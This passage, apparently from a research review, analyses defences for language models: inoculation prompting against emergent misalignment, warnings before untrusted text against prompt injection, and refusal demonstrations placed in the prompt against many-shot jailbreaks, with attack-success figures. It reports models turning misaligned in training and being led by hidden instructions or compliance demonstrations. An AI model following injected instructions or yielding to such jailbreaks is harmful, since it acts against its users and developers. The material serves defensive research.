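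DeepSeek showed no such rise without inoculation, which weakens the support this result seems to give the error-driven view. Its rate was 18% to 25% at every rank and trended slightly downward. If surprising examples always changed a model more, the rate should have risen. The more surprising answers also tended to come from smaller or less similar models, so their style may have mattered as well as their surprisal.

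Newer versions of inoculation are designed to make the trait harder to revive. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a selective version, which produced less of the unwanted trait than the standard version in all 36 comparisons where the prompts didn't ask for the trait. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a specially trained token that users can't type. When users typed the English label from another version of inoculation, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 8% for the new token. On one of the three models, the new token also weakened a trait the researchers wanted to keep.

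Developers already use inoculation despite these problems. *Conditional misalignment* cites an Anthropic report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. It works best when developers know in advance which trait they want to prevent. Inoculating legitimate training data seems to do little harm. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they inoculated data that didn't contain the unwanted behaviour, although one model became worse at following instructions. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request.

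### Warnings before untrusted text

Inoculation during training uses an instruction that requests bad behaviour, which the developer can remove afterwards. In a prompt, that instruction would still be there when the model answered, so the method can't be used unchanged. The nearest equivalent is to warn the model that the next document may contain a hidden instruction and tell the model to ignore it.

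Every view except retrieval gives a clear reason to expect a warning to help. The warning makes a hidden instruction less surprising, makes it less likely that the instruction came from the user, and gives the model a reason for distrust. On the retrieval view, a warning could help only as one more instruction for the model to find and follow, which training on instruction ranking also encourages. So we can't tell from a warning's success which view is right.

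The available studies measured how warnings affect a model's behaviour, but none seems to have measured whether a warning lowered the surprisal of the text that followed, or whether this explained its effect. The warnings in the study of automatic grading helped, as did the label "bad examples" in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Wichers and colleagues tried safety instructions on models that had already learned a bad habit in training, and the instructions generally helped less than inoculation would have.

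A neutral announcement would be more informative than a warning. For example, a sentence before the article about tomatoes could state that the page contains a request for rhyme, without saying whether to follow it. If the request influences the model because it is surprising, the announcement alone should make the model less likely to rhyme. The announcement might instead make rhyming more likely by drawing attention to the request.

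Users sometimes want a model to follow instructions it finds in a document, and a warning broad enough to stop every injection could also interfere with this. For example, someone who asks an agent to install a program from its manual needs the agent to follow the manual.

### Examples of good behaviour in the prompt

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proposed that developers also counter jailbreak demonstrations by placing a few examples of refusing harmful requests in the prompt. Chen and colleagues compared this defence with a single refusal in different positions, using many-shot jailbreaks with 32 demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B.

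| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Ten safe examples | 55.0% |
| One refusal at the start | 58.0% |
| One refusal in the middle of the attack | 42.5% |
| One refusal at the end, after the harmful request | 4.2% |

Chen and colleagues explain the last result as a strong corrective step of gradient descent that moves the model's activity on the harmful request back towards refusal. But these models process text from left to right, so a demonstration placed after the request can affect only what they compute afterwards.

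On the error-driven view, a refusal should have a large effect after 32 examples of compliance because it is surprising. But the size of the effect is hard to explain. If we treat the success rates as the probability of compliance, a delta rule would need a learning rate of about 0.93 for one refusal to reduce it from 63.5% to 4.2%. At that rate, the attacker would have needed only one demonstration of compliance for the jailbreak instead of 32.

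The view that the model simply weighs evidence has a different problem, because on that view the same refusal should count equally wherever it appears. Retrieval fits the result better if the model gives more weight to recent text, or if the refusal at the end is the closest example of what to write next. Either of the other views could also include a strong preference for recent text, so the experiment counts against only their simplest forms.

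With the refusal at the end, the attack succeeded at most about 4% of the time on Llama and 2.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, even as the number of demonstrations grew from 32 to 256. A refusal near the start had little effect even with 32 demonstrations, so in a long conversation a developer would probably have to add the refusal again before each answer.

The defence only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that can look harmful, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, whereas a defence that retrained the model raised it to 28.0%. On a similar test, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. Attackers who learned the wording of the fixed refusal might still be able to write requests that get around it.
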